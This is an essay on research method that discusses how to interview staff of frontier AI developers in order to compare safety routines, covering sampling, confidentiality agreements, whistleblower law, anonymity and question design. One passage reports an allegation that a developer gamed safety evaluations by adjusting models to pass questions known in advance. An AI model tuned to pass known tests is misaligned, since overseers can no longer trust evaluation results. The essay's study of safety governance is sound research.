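The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. They were semi-structured, with 14 core questions and follow-ups where needed. Participants spoke for themselves, not for their employers. The team generalised affiliations, describing a participant as, for example, a research scientist at a "Frontier AI Company", but an appendix names one PhD student's university.

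Twenty of Field and colleagues' 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This proportion cannot be generalised to all AI researchers, because the team looked for people who had written about the subject and found others through an alignment programme. The team acknowledges that the sample was not random and says it deliberately included contrarians.

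Even with different questions, the team could not have used the same sample to compare the companies' safety routines. With seven current employees across five companies, at least two companies had one informant or none. The team describes all eleven current and former frontier employees as research scientists, so nobody in the sample is listed as writing safety policy or approving releases. Readers also cannot tell which answers come from the same company, because affiliations were generalised.

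The acceptance rate is a bigger problem for someone who needs to interview people in particular roles. At one in seven, forty interviews would take roughly 290 invitations, which is feasible if any researcher will do. But a developer might have only three managers who approve releases. If each accepted independently at this rate, the chance that all three declined would be almost two in three, and the chance of interviewing at least one at each of the five developers would be below 1%. The rate for managers is probably lower, since Littig's rule of thumb is that access gets harder as rank rises.

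### How refusal, referral and gatekeeping tilt the comparison

A low acceptance rate does more harm because people at different companies refuse for different reasons. Suppose that half the test engineers at each of two developers think the hacking test is rushed. At the first, critics and defenders are equally willing to talk, but at the second, critics fear for their jobs and only defenders accept. The researcher will hear complaints only about the first company, so the second will look better because its employees are more afraid. If she then makes up for the refusals by interviewing people who left the second company in anger, the bias may reverse.

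A researcher can't correct for the effect of refusals without knowing who refused. Field and colleagues report the total number of invitations but do not break it down by company or recruitment route, or give reasons for refusal. A researcher comparing developers should at least log every invitation by company, role and route, and distinguish refusals from non-replies. If nine in ten engineers declined at one developer and half declined at another, readers should know this before they see any difference between the two.

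Referrals solve part of the access problem, since an engineer is more likely to answer a message that mentions a colleague. They also tend to lead to people who think alike. Participants in the study by Field and colleagues generally reported that their coworkers shared their views. The second and third informants from one circle of friends may therefore add little to what the first said, while seeming to confirm it. This is a bigger problem when comparing developers if the chain starts in the safety team at one and in the product team at another. Field and colleagues asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. This helps, but it reaches only people whom the participant knows and is willing to name. Starting two separate chains at each company, from the same two departments, would improve a comparison more.

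The company may also decide whom the researcher meets. Littig describes secretaries, personal assistants and PR departments that a researcher has to persuade before reaching a senior person. She also lists reasons why people agree to take part, including the hope of learning something useful and the prestige of working with a well-known institution. A developer that expects a favourable account has more reason to cooperate, and its press office will presumably put forward people who present the company well. Those people may be truthful and still not know, for example, that a test was cut short.

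To limit a company's influence over who is interviewed, a researcher can ask for a list of everyone in a role and choose from it herself. Some developers will refuse. If one developer nominates its informants and another lets her choose, she should compare only people she found independently at both, even if that leaves her with two engineers at each company and no manager.

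## Confidentiality: what informants may say and what researchers may print

An engineer who agrees to an interview about release reviews owes her employer secrecy. Her employment contract probably covers trade secrets, such as how the company trains its models. A non-disclosure agreement forbids her to pass on other confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids her to criticise the company, even by citing facts that are already public. The researcher separately promises her confidentiality, usually by agreeing not to publish anything that identifies her. This promise makes her employer less likely to find out what she said, but it doesn't give her permission to say it.

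Both kinds of confidentiality remove content before, during and after the interview. The duty to the employer leads some people to decline and others to rule out topics in advance. Even before the first interview, the researcher's promise limits what she can publish. If readers know that a study covers five developers and she promises one informant not to name his company, she can't name the other four either, because readers would identify the fifth by elimination. During the interview, informants leave out details, and the researcher may stop asking for dates she can't print. Afterwards she cuts whatever might identify someone, and informants may withdraw quotations.

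Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements distort comparisons between developers differently. A non-disclosure agreement removes favourable and unfavourable details alike. Under a non-disparagement agreement, a former employee may praise the safety team's power to delay a release but may not mention that managers ignored the team. If only one of two developers uses non-disparagement agreements, its former staff will give the more favourable account even if everyone tells the truth.

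### The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade departing employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which Piper thought were likely worth millions of dollars. OpenAI's chief executive replied that the company had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). Within a week of Piper's report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel vested equity. It was also releasing a majority of them from the non-disparagement terms (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers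 From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024).

Altman's reply may be accurate, but a threat can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out. A researcher who interviewed former OpenAI staff in early 2024 could not have asked them whether the agreement had affected their answers, because they were not allowed to mention it. A commenter in *OpenAI fallout*, an online discussion, noticed that the release did not fully solve this, because anyone still under the agreement could not say so, and outsiders therefore couldn't tell whom OpenAI had released.

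In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter about the industry's safety culture. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found their public charges thin. One organiser, a former OpenAI governance researcher, made only one specific complaint in the press, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might have kept the group from saying more. That is plausible, but the group's public statements would have been just as limited if its members had nothing more to report.

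Lifetime bans on criticism did not end with OpenAI's change. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes a dispute in autumn 2026 over such a clause at Google DeepMind in Britain. On 30 October, an executive told staff that Google would not enforce it against people who leave. A few days later, a spokesperson said that contracts for new hires no longer restricted criticism after employment, but existing contracts stayed as they were. Two employees described the clause to the Washington Post anonymously because, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, they feared action from the company. One doubted that Google could enforce it and concluded that it was meant to intimidate people. An interviewer may therefore meet two DeepMind engineers with the same job and different contracts, and should ask each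 what they think they are free to discuss.

Ordinary confidentiality rules still apply. In early October 2026, Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies, while a member of Congress said it looked as if the company was firing whistleblowers. OpenAI did not identify the information or the recipient, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Outside safety organisations are among those who want to interview developers' staff, and employees who read the news will presumably be more careful with them.

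Informants are sometimes cautious because they don't know what they are allowed to say. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that employees may hold back from outside reviewers for fear of breaching a confidentiality agreement, and recommend that managers explain what the agreement covers. A researcher could ask every developer in her study for such an explanation in writing. If some developers permit less than others, she would then know which differences in detail to expect.

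### What whistleblower laws cover

California's SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most powerful AI models, includes protections for whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) dates its signing to 29 September 2025. The law bars these developers from retaliating against certain employees for making certain reports, or from using contracts to prevent those reports. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), employees may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar safety role who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include academic researchers or journalists. The Institute for Law & AI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, points out that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure,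 even when danger is imminent.

The report must also concern a violation of the transparency law or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". This is a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The section protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but an older California law protects all employees who report violations of law to a government agency or a superior. Neither protects contractors, although the Institute for Law & AI points out that developers often hire them for red teaming and safety evaluations. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill.

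Suppose an engineer at a large developer knows that the published safety framework gives a misleading account of the release review. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how such a company manages catastrophic risks, so she is protected if she reports this to the Attorney General. The law does not protect her if she gives the same information to a university researcher. It doesn't forbid the conversation, but her confidentiality agreement still applies. Most of what an interviewer wants to know, such as how many people sit on the release committee, isn't evidence of wrongdoing or danger anyway.

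British law has a similar limit. According to IBTimes UK, it voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. But the worker must reasonably believe that the information is in the public interest and tends to show something like a crime, a legal breach or a danger to health and safety. A description of an ordinary release review will rarely qualify. Researchers in either place should not tell informants that whistleblower law covers the interview.

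Researchers can ask employees about the procedures SB 53 requires. Developers must inform covered employees of their rights, for example in a written notice each year. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously and send monthly updates to the person who raised one. An employee can probably say, without revealing a secret, whether she received the notice and knows how to use the channel. For now, researchers may have fewer companies to compare than they expect. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI as publicly known to meet the law's definition of a large developer.

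### Four codes for a missing answer

Many interviews will contain questions the informant did not answer, and the reason matters. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) scored what developers publish about topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. To help explain the gaps, they also interviewed ten people: five from for-profit companies, two from non-profits, two from academia and one from a civil society organisation. Their interview guide invites people to say if they are "not able to or permitted to answer specific questions".

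This invitation is useful because some of the guide's questions are delicate. One is whether the organisation ran evaluations that it did not report, and why. "There weren't any", "I wouldn't know" and "I can't discuss that" are different answers, but a researcher could easily record all three as a blank. A researcher comparing developers can build on the invitation by recording every missing answer under one of four codes.

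| Code | What the informant indicates | What the researcher can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No such routine | She is in a position to know, and the company doesn't do this | The company reportedly lacks the routine |
| Does not know | The matter lies outside her work | Someone in another role must answer |
| May not say | She believes that a duty to her employer forbids an answer | Nothing about the routine |
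| Declines | She would rather not answer, with or without a reason | Nothing about the routine |

Suppose a researcher asks about twenty routines at each of two developers, and the informants describe twelve at each. The researcher codes the other eight answers at the first developer as "no such routine" twice, "does not know" once and "may not say" five times. At the second, the codes are "no such routine" seven times and "does not know" once. If the researcher printed only blanks for these answers, the developers would look equal. The codes show that the first lacks between two and eight of the routines, while the second lacks seven or eight. The first developer probably has more of these routines, but the interviews can't establish it.

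Informants do not always make the distinction clear. An engineer who says "we don't have that" may mean only that she has never heard of it, so the interviewer should ask how she knows before recording "no such routine". "May not say" records what the informant believes about her contract, which may forbid less than she thinks. Someone under an agreement like OpenAI's old one could not even cite the agreement as her reason for not answering. Interviewers should therefore let people decline without explanation and record this as "declines". Some of those people will be under a legal duty not to answer, so the researcher should also report the combined total for "may not say" and "declines".

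A refusal to answer can also reveal confidential information. If an engineer talks freely about every test that a model passed and then says she may not discuss the last one, the interviewer will guess that the model failed it. To avoid this, the interviewer can go through the topics beforehand and ask which are off limits. The engineer can then exclude test results as a whole, and the researcher can leave them out of the comparison for both developers.

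### How a description can identify one person

Re-identification means working out who an anonymous informant is from the published details. It is easy when few people fit the description. If each of five developers has three managers who approve releases, "a release manager at a frontier developer" fits fifteen people. Naming the company reduces this to three, and adding that she approved a release in a particular week may leave only one, in which case omitting her name does very little to protect her.

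Colleagues and employers can identify an informant much more easily than strangers can because they know who was at a meeting or who tends to use a certain phrase. Anyone who referred the informant to the researcher may also know that she took part. The Institute for Law & AI warns of the same problem with the anonymous reporting channels that SB 53 requires. If only a small group may use the channel, the company can probably work out who wrote a report, and the law does not explicitly bar it from trying.

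Published interview studies contain details that could help readers identify interviewees. Reuel and colleagues withhold demographic information but list each person's type of employer, work and country. France, Canada and the UK each had only one of the ten interviewees. Each interviewee has a tag, such as FP2, so a reader can collect everything the paper attributes to the one in France. Field and colleagues list one academic in their study of automated AI research only as a professor, but an appendix adds that the university is in China. These details don't name anybody and may be harmless in such a large field, but similar details about an employee of a frontier developer would be riskier because there are so few of those companies.

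### What the remedies cost

Researchers can protect informants by generalising their affiliations, as Field and colleagues did. This is sensible in a study of individual opinions, but a comparison of developers has to distinguish between them. Researchers can instead call the companies A, B and C, so that readers can tell which accounts describe the same company. However, one recognisable detail, such as the month in which company B replaced its safety framework, would then identify B in every statement about it.

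Composite descriptions combine several informants into one imaginary person or one typical case. This hides individuals well, but a composite drawn from several companies may describe a routine that no company has, combining one developer's committee with another's veto. A researcher who makes one composite per company can still compare companies, but she hides disagreements between colleagues. If an engineer and a manager disagree about whether the safety team can stop a release, their disagreement may be her best evidence that the company has a written rule it doesn't follow.

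Quote approval lets informants check their words before publication. Field and colleagues offered this and gave people 48 hours after the interview to adjust their answers or withdraw. An informant can spot a revealing detail that a researcher would miss, such as a nickname that only one team uses. But people with more to fear will delete more, which can make a company look better than it is, as refusals to be interviewed can. The researcher could limit approval to factual errors and identifying details, and publish how many passages people at each company changed or withdrew.

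A researcher can also publish only aggregate results, for example that three of five developers let their safety team delay a release. Readers learn that practice varies, but not which companies to ask about it. Totals give no protection when all the answers are the same. Reporting that none of the five developers has a certain routine reveals each company's answer and, if the researcher interviewed only one person at each, what all five people said.

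If the researcher removes the company names, readers can't check comparisons between companies or check an account against the company's published framework, and the company can't point out mistakes. Deleting the interviews makes these limits permanent. Field and colleagues told participants that they would delete even the anonymised transcripts when the research was complete, which protects participants but prevents anyone from coding the interviews again.

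Reuel and colleagues avoided part of the problem by leaving company names out of the interviews but naming companies in the rest of the study. They scored 186 reports that developers published with their models for detail, from 0 to 3. Google averaged 1.30 and Mistral 0.32, and anyone can look up the reports and dispute the scores. One explanation came from an interviewee at a for-profit company, who said that the environment had become a "touchy subject" and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Readers can check that reporting on environmental impact declined, but not whether any particular company kept quiet for this reason.

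Accusations about secret practices usually can't be checked against public records. Employees of the company Gladstone AI spoke with more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, for a report commissioned by the US State Department. According to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024), the report printed concerns that some staff at these developers had shared privately, without naming them or their companies. One attributed a "lax approach to safety" to a wish not to slow down the company's work. Another feared that their company could not contain the very powerful AI it expected to build soon. A person described as having direct knowledge of one developer's practices judged that the developer was gaming safety evaluations by adjusting models to pass questions known in advance.

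Anonymity probably made these accounts possible. One of the report's writers told Perrigo that many of the people who raised concerns expected to lose influence over important decisions if they went public. Hardly any of them would have agreed to a study that named their employer, and a company is unlikely to call its own approach to safety lax in a written answer.

Readers can't use the accounts to compare the four companies, because they don't know whether the company with the lax approach is also the one that was gaming evaluations. If it is, one developer may be much worse than the others, and if not, the problems may be common. Each company could assume that the accusations referred to a rival. Perrigo's article does not say how many of the 200 experts worked at AI developers, or how many of those had no complaints. Perrigo called the project a "clearing house" for researchers who doubted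 that their organisations would avoid catastrophe, so satisfied staff had less reason to come forward. Gladstone could have told readers more without exposing anyone. A second researcher, under the same promise of confidentiality, could have checked which accounts came from the same company and published only whether the complaints were concentrated at one developer.

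## What a fixed question sequence holds constant

An interviewer who asks one release manager "Who approves a new model?" and another "You have a committee for that, don't you?" will probably get different answers even if both companies approve models the same way. A fixed question sequence prevents this, but survey researchers have debated for decades whether identical wording is enough to make answers comparable.

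### The case for a strict script

Survey researchers call the strict form standardised interviewing. Conrad and Schober describe its rules in *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*. The interviewer reads each question exactly as written and never explains what it means. If the respondent asks for help, the interviewer may only probe neutrally, for instance by repeating the question or asking how the respondent understands it.

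The argument for these rules is that interviewers differ in what they know and expect, and can pass their expectations on to the respondent if they choose their own words. Fixed wording prevents this in the question itself. A fixed order means that everyone who answers the fifth question has just answered the same four others. Neutral probes are necessary because an interviewer can read a question exactly as written and then ask a leading follow-up, such as "So nobody really checks?" If the wording, order and probes are all the same, differences between answers should not come from the interviewer.

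A script also helps a researcher who conducts every interview herself. By her tenth interview, she may have heard of a safeguard she did not know about during the first. If she starts asking about it, the developers she interviews last will seem to have more safeguards than the ones she interviewed first.

Conrad and Schober (2000) report that interviewers departed from strict standardisation 20% of the time on average at one survey organisation, and between 4% and 36% of the time at another, depending on the question. Researchers who say they used a fixed sequence should therefore record how often interviewers departed from it, and on which questions.

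Defenders of standardised interviewing also assume that nearly everyone understands a well-tested question in the same way. If that is wrong, two people can interpret the same wording differently and so answer different questions.

### When the same words mean different things

The anthropologists Lucy Suchman and Brigitte Jordan challenged this assumption in *Interactional troubles in face-to-face survey interviews* (1990), which describes the survey interview as a procedure that relies on ordinary conversation but suppresses crucial parts of it. In ordinary conversation, someone who hears the word "committee" can ask what kind the speaker means, but a strict interviewer has to withhold the answer. Suchman and Jordan later argued that researchers should standardise a question's meaning rather than its wording. *Survey interviews as talk in interaction*, a response to their article, warns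 against concluding that researchers should try to remove the interaction from interviews, since they cannot.

Conrad and Schober compared the two approaches in a laboratory experiment, published as a journal article in 1997. They needed to know the right answer to every question, so they gave respondents fictional floor plans, shopping receipts and short texts to answer from. Twenty-two telephone interviewers from the US Census Bureau conducted 43 interviews using 12 questions from government surveys on employment, housing and purchases. All the interviewers spent about an hour learning the official definitions. Half then trained to read the questions without ever explaining them. The others trained to read the same questions and then say whatever would help the respondent understand them as the survey's designers intended.

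Half of the questions fitted the respondent's fictional situation easily, and half did not. One question was how many half bathrooms a house had. This is easy to answer when a room has a toilet and a sink, but complicated when it has only one fixture, because the official definition requires two and few people know that.

In the easy cases, respondents answered correctly 97% of the time in strict interviews and 98% in flexible ones. In the complicated cases, they answered correctly 28% of the time in strict interviews and 87% in flexible ones. But flexible interviews took a median of 11.47 minutes, compared with 3.41 for strict ones.

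Flexible interviewers rarely misled respondents, though defenders of standardisation fear that they will. When these interviewers gave explicit information, some of it was inaccurate about 7% of the time, and fewer than half of the respondents who received inaccurate information then answered wrongly.

Conrad and Schober made half of the cases complicated on purpose, so the gain in a real survey depends on how often such cases come up. They later tested flexible interviewing on a national sample of people answering questions about their own housing and purchases. According to Conrad's summary in *Conversational Interviewing*, everyone first had a strict interview, then half had a flexible one and the rest had a second strict one. The flexible group changed their answers more often, and their reasons fitted the official definitions better. In another national survey, West, Conrad and colleagues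 found that flexible interviewing improved answers without making them depend much more on who asked the questions (*Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, 2018).

These results are strong evidence against using a strict script to study AI developers, where complicated cases are probably the norm. "New model" and "approval" have no official definitions, and each company has built its own procedures. However, the respondents with fictional floor plans had no reason to make a house look good. An interviewer who freely explains to a safety manager what counts as a proper approval may also be telling her which answer would look good.

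Conrad and Schober suggest a compromise in which interviewers read out a scripted definition when a respondent asks for help. They expect this to improve accuracy less than free explanation does. Most people who need a definition do not realise it, so they don't ask. In complicated cases in Conrad and Schober's data, interviewers who could explain freely gave information 90% of the time, but respondents had asked for it only 39% of the time. A researcher comparing developers should therefore read the definition to every informant before asking the question.

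### Two interview studies with slippery terms

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) put a standard list of questions to 17 AI safety experts and concluded that they had often answered subtly different questions. It defined "human-level AI" as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person. Participants often called this a poor definition, proposed another and talked about that instead. When asked about an "existential catastrophe", most had in mind the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but some described an AI takeover and others lasting damage to society.

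The questions also changed over the months of interviewing, and the author did not always read them as written, so some of the variation may come from the interviewer. Still, the first example shows that informants who dislike a definition may not follow it. The looser format also makes counts harder to interpret. Not every topic came up in every interview, so the author cautions that when seven people expressed a view, the other ten did not necessarily disagree.

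Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, asked software developers an open question about their "AI safety" considerations. The 16 people whose interviews they analysed build products on models trained by others, so they are not informants about frontier developers. One took safety to mean that a model's answers should not be offensive or break local law. Another talked about stolen data, attackers getting round a model's restrictions, and AI-written code that introduces a serious bug. A third thought of privacy and whether documents supported the model's answers.

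The interviewer added to this pattern by steering people back to technical failures when they brought up carbon emissions or superintelligence. But the three answers above came near the start, in reply to the broad question. Gao and colleagues sensibly replaced "AI safety" with "AI failure" in their analysis, and in a follow-up survey they asked 86 people about concrete failures instead of the abstract term.

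In a comparison of companies, a researcher could mistake such differences between people's jobs for differences between their employers' priorities.

### How economists compared 732 factories

The best evidence that interviews can produce comparable accounts of organisations comes from manufacturing. *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007) covers 732 medium-sized firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The interviewers telephoned plant managers, who are senior enough to have an overview and close enough to the work to know what happens. Each interview took about 50 minutes and covered 18 practices in a set order, from running the production line to dismissing poor performers.

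For each practice, the interviewer began with a broad question, such as how the firm tracks production, and kept asking what people actually did until she could score the firm from 1 to 5. A written grid described what a 1, a 3 and a 5 looked like. On performance tracking, a firm scored 1 if its manager looked at figures only when something seemed wrong. One American manager had last asked for his reports eight months earlier, when he had them printed for a week until output rose.

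The managers did not know they were being scored, so they had less idea which answers would look good. The interviewers knew the firm's name but nothing about its finances, so they could not score a firm higher for being profitable.

To test the scores, Bloom and Van Reenen had a different interviewer speak to a different manager at 64 of the firms, usually at another plant. The two sets of overall scores had a correlation of 0.734. Higher scores also went with higher productivity, profitability, market value and sales growth, taken from company accounts and stock market data. Moving from the bottom quarter of firms to the top quarter went with 3.2% to 7.5% higher productivity, depending on what the researchers controlled for. Firms with low scores were more likely to go bankrupt in the following year, though only eight firms did.

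These links do not prove that good management causes success, and managers of successful firms may describe their firms more cheerfully. Bloom and Van Reenen reply that if cheerfulness raised the scores, recent improvement should have the strongest effect, yet the scores had no significant relation to the previous year's productivity growth. This only partly answers the objection, because managers at firms that have done well for years may be cheerful too.

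Interviewers in the survey chose follow-up questions as they went, much like the flexible interviewers in the half-bathroom experiment, so the survey is not evidence for a strict script. Bloom and Van Reenen held the topics, their order and the scoring standard constant. A researcher preparing systematising interviews, which collect the same facts from everyone, can do the same.

### Where AI developers differ from factories

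An interviewer studying AI developers can't copy the conditions in which a fixed question sequence worked so well for Bloom and Van Reenen. They kept their interviewers unprejudiced by choosing firms the interviewers would not have heard of, with a median of 675 employees. Anyone competent to interview engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic will already have heard of those companies. An interviewer who has read about a company's accidents, or admires its research, may ask harder or easier follow-up questions without noticing. Scripted probes, which she writes in advance and uses only when a stated condition applies, leave less room for this bias.

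Informants at AI developers are also likely to guess that someone will score their answers, since outsiders already grade the companies' safety frameworks. Hiding the scoring would also be harder to justify than it was with the plant managers. Stanford's ethics committee accepted that deception because it was temporary and the confidential data put the managers at no risk. An engineer who describes a confidential release review takes a risk, and she should know what the researcher will do with her answers.

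With only five AI developers, researchers could not reliably identify which interviewers scored generously and correct for it. Bloom and Van Reenen could do this because each of their interviewers conducted more than 50 interviews on average. A repeat-interview correlation would also be unreliable, because with only five pairs of scores even a correlation of 0.734 could easily arise by chance.

Bloom and Van Reenen report in *New approaches to surveying organizations* that they had interviewers switch countries. If one interviewer covers only American firms and another only French ones, nobody can tell a difference between the countries from a difference between the interviewers. Their advice works even in a small study. Two researchers studying five developers should each conduct interviews at all five.

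The survey also excluded firms with more than 10,000 employees, since one or two interviews reveal less about a company whose sites differ. Google and Meta far exceed that limit, so one informant's account may describe only the part of the company where she works.

The most serious problem is that a researcher who scores safety routines has no measure of how safe a company is to check the scores against. Bloom and Van Reenen could use company accounts to test whether firms with higher scores made more money. The number of incidents a company reports won't work as a safety measure, since a company that looks harder for problems will find more. The scores can therefore describe how a routine works, but they do not establish that a higher score means less danger.

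### Four questions about one approval

One routine that suits this method is approving a new model for wide use inside the company. The researcher first has to define internal deployment. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that earlier writers counted a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company could use it, so a model stopped counting once it was publicly released. They prefer to count any model that a developer uses for privileged tasks, such as AI research or maintaining its core systems, even if customers can use the same model. Their definition leaves out a new model that staff use only to draft emails.

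For a question about approval, the important moment is when many employees first get the model. The interviewer could read this aloud to every informant:

"I'm using 'new model' to mean one that customers can't use yet, and 'wide internal use' to mean that at least a hundred employees can use it in their everyday work without asking for individual permission. Testing the model doesn't count as everyday work."

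The number one hundred is arbitrary, but it makes answers easier to compare than if each informant decided what "wide" meant. The interviewer also needs a prepared answer for cases the definition does not settle. If an informant asks about an updated version of an older model, the interviewer could reply, "Count it as new if it had further training." If the informant objects to the definition, as many did in *Big Picture AI Safety*, the interviewer could say, "I'd like to hear yours at the end, but please use mine for now."

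Four questions follow, and the second requests the latest case.

| Question | When to probe | Scripted probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How does a new model get from the team that trained it into wide internal use? | The informant names a group but no role | Who in that group has the final say? |
| 2. Please take me through the latest time this happened. You needn't name the model. | She describes the usual procedure | Did it happen that way this time? |
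| 3. What did anyone know about that model's risks before wide use began, and how did they know? | She mentions a test | Who had seen the results by then? |
| | She has described any approval or test | Which of these steps did a written rule require? |
| 4. Could any one person have stopped wide use that time without anyone else's agreement? | She says yes | What is that person's role? |

Question 1 avoids the word "approve" because "Who approves it?" would suggest that somebody should. Question 2 asks for the latest case because what a company does can differ from its rules. Bloom and Van Reenen found examples essential for this reason. Most organisations have a procedure for dismissing people who do poor work, but many seldom use it, so the interviewers asked what the firm would do about a poor performer and then asked for a recent example. Asking for the latest case also prevents informants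 from picking the one that makes the company look best.

The researcher scores the latest case on a grid from 0 to 4. To reach a level, a case must meet the requirements of that level and of every lower level except 0.

| Score | What happened in the latest case |
|---|---|
| 0 | Wide use began before anyone had approved it |
| 1 | Someone approved it beforehand |
| 2 | The approver had seen results of safety tests on that model |
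| 3 | A written rule required both the approval and the tests |
| 4 | Someone outside the team that built the model could have stopped wide use alone |

Each level describes something that either happened or did not. Bloom and Van Reenen recommend such absolute scales because what people mean by "good" and "poor" depends on their experience. A manager who used to work at Toyota, where staff follow production minute by minute, might call daily checks poor, while someone from a factory with no formal checks would call them excellent. Similarly, an engineer who has worked at a careful developer could call an ordinary approval poor.

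Asking about the latest case can reverse how two developers compare. Developer A's written policy requires a committee to read the test results and approve each model, and the head of security can veto it. But in the latest case, engineers opened access on a Friday and the committee approved it on Monday. At developer B, the head of research read the test results and gave permission beforehand, although no rule required her to. A scores 0 and B scores 2. A researcher who asked only about the rules would have scored A at 4 and B far below it.

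The latest case may have been unusual, and A may normally follow its policy, so the researcher should publish the reported rule next to the score. If an informant says she is not allowed to discuss the tests but that someone approved the model beforehand, the researcher should report a range from 1 to 4.

Some routines won't fit the grid. A developer might use software that gives all staff access to a model as soon as it passes a series of safety tests. No person approves the model, so it scores 0, even though the tests may be stricter than a hurried committee's review. Pilot interviews with former employees could reveal such cases early enough for the researcher to change the grid before the main interviews. If she changes it halfway through them, she has to score the earlier ones again.

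One routine is also a weak basis for ranking companies. In the factory survey, repeat scores for a single practice had a correlation of 0.502, compared with 0.734 for the average of all 18 practices. If each set of questions takes ten minutes, an interviewer can cover about six routines in an hour. A second researcher could listen and score the answers separately, as *WMS Methodology* recommends. That is the guide to the World Management Survey, which grew out of the factory study.

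### Why the open questions come first

An order effect occurs when an earlier question changes the answer to a later one. People look for, and easily find, clues about what the interviewer wants to hear. Bloom and Van Reenen describe an experiment by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz in which people wrote about newspaper stories of mass murderers. Those given paper with the letterhead of an "Institute of Personality Research" wrote more about the murderers' personalities, while those given paper from an "Institute of Social Research" wrote more about their social environment.

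A closed question, which allows only a few answers, gives a much stronger clue than a letterhead. If the interviewer began with question 4, the informant would learn that a good routine includes someone who can stop the model. She might then mention such a person when describing the latest case, even if nobody had thought of that person at the time. When question 2 comes first, she has to decide whom to include in her account.

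Open questions also tend to produce higher-quality answers than closed ones but cost more, according to *International data on measuring management practices* (Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, 2016), which compared the two in surveys of management. In the factory survey, interviewers kept the few closed questions for the end because such questions made the conversation feel like filling in a form. They also started with the production line, the least controversial topic, and left pay and dismissals until last. Bloom and Van Reenen present that order as a way to get managers to take part, so their account is not evidence that it made the answers more accurate.

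An interviewer can ask for the latest case early and still leave free storytelling until after the fixed questions, because the interviewer decides which case to discuss and asks everyone for the same kind.

Order effects still occur when every informant is asked the same questions in the same order. A fixed order makes these effects the same across interviews only if informants react alike. For example, an early question about test results may be routine at one developer but alarming at another that has just had to withdraw a model.

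A researcher who covers several routines also has to decide where to put the closed questions. If she leaves them all until the end of the hour, she will lose them whenever an informant has to go, and busy managers will have to go more often than engineers. It is safer to end each routine with its own closed question. But an informant who has just been asked who could have stopped the model will expect the same question about incident reports, and may volunteer an answer. The researcher can still compare incident reporting at two developers, because both informants had already heard the earlier question. She should be more careful about saying that one developer handles incident reports better than it handles approvals.

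## Self-serving answers and how interviewers deal with them

Informants who are asked a fixed sequence of questions still differ in their reasons to answer frankly. Suppose a developer's testers should have ten working days with the final version of a model before release, but managers cut this to four for the latest model. An interviewer who asks five employees how long the testers had could get one lie and four other answers that mislead without being lies.

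### Five ways an answer departs from practice

If the release manager remembers the four days but tells the interviewer it was ten, that is deliberate concealment. This is probably what most people have in mind when they distrust interviews with company staff.

When an interviewer asks how many days the testers had, a head of policy might reply that safety testing is part of every stage of development, as she has already told journalists and regulators. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the question. Developers have many such lines ready. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that companies cannot guarantee safe behaviour with today's training and testing methods. Companies therefore tacitly admit these shortcomings in public and announce research programmes to address them. The paper analyses public statements, not interviews, but an employee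 who knows those statements by heart can easily repeat one to an interviewer. Interviewers can often recognise a rehearsed line because it describes intentions or plans when the question was about something that had already happened.

The head of evaluations says "ten days" because that is the rule, without thinking about the latest release. In *Theory in Practice* (1974), the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished people's espoused theory, which is how they say they act, from their theory-in-use, which governs what they do. People may not notice that the two differ, so the head of evaluations can be sincere. Argyris and Schön thought an observer has to infer a theory-in-use from behaviour, because people asked for it will state their espoused theory.

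Informants who describe only the written procedure can also make their company look worse than it is. If a developer's testers always spend a week trying out a model before the official test begins, but the procedure doesn't mention it, these informants will leave that week out.

The engineer who ran the test remembers that time was short but that her team finished everything important. Because nothing went wrong after the release, she has forgotten that she asked for another week. Lamont and Swidler (2014) warn in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing* that interviews encourage people to tell coherent stories. When people look back on their lives from the present, events seem to have had a direction that they lacked at the time. Similarly, people can easily remember a release as well prepared because it turned out well.

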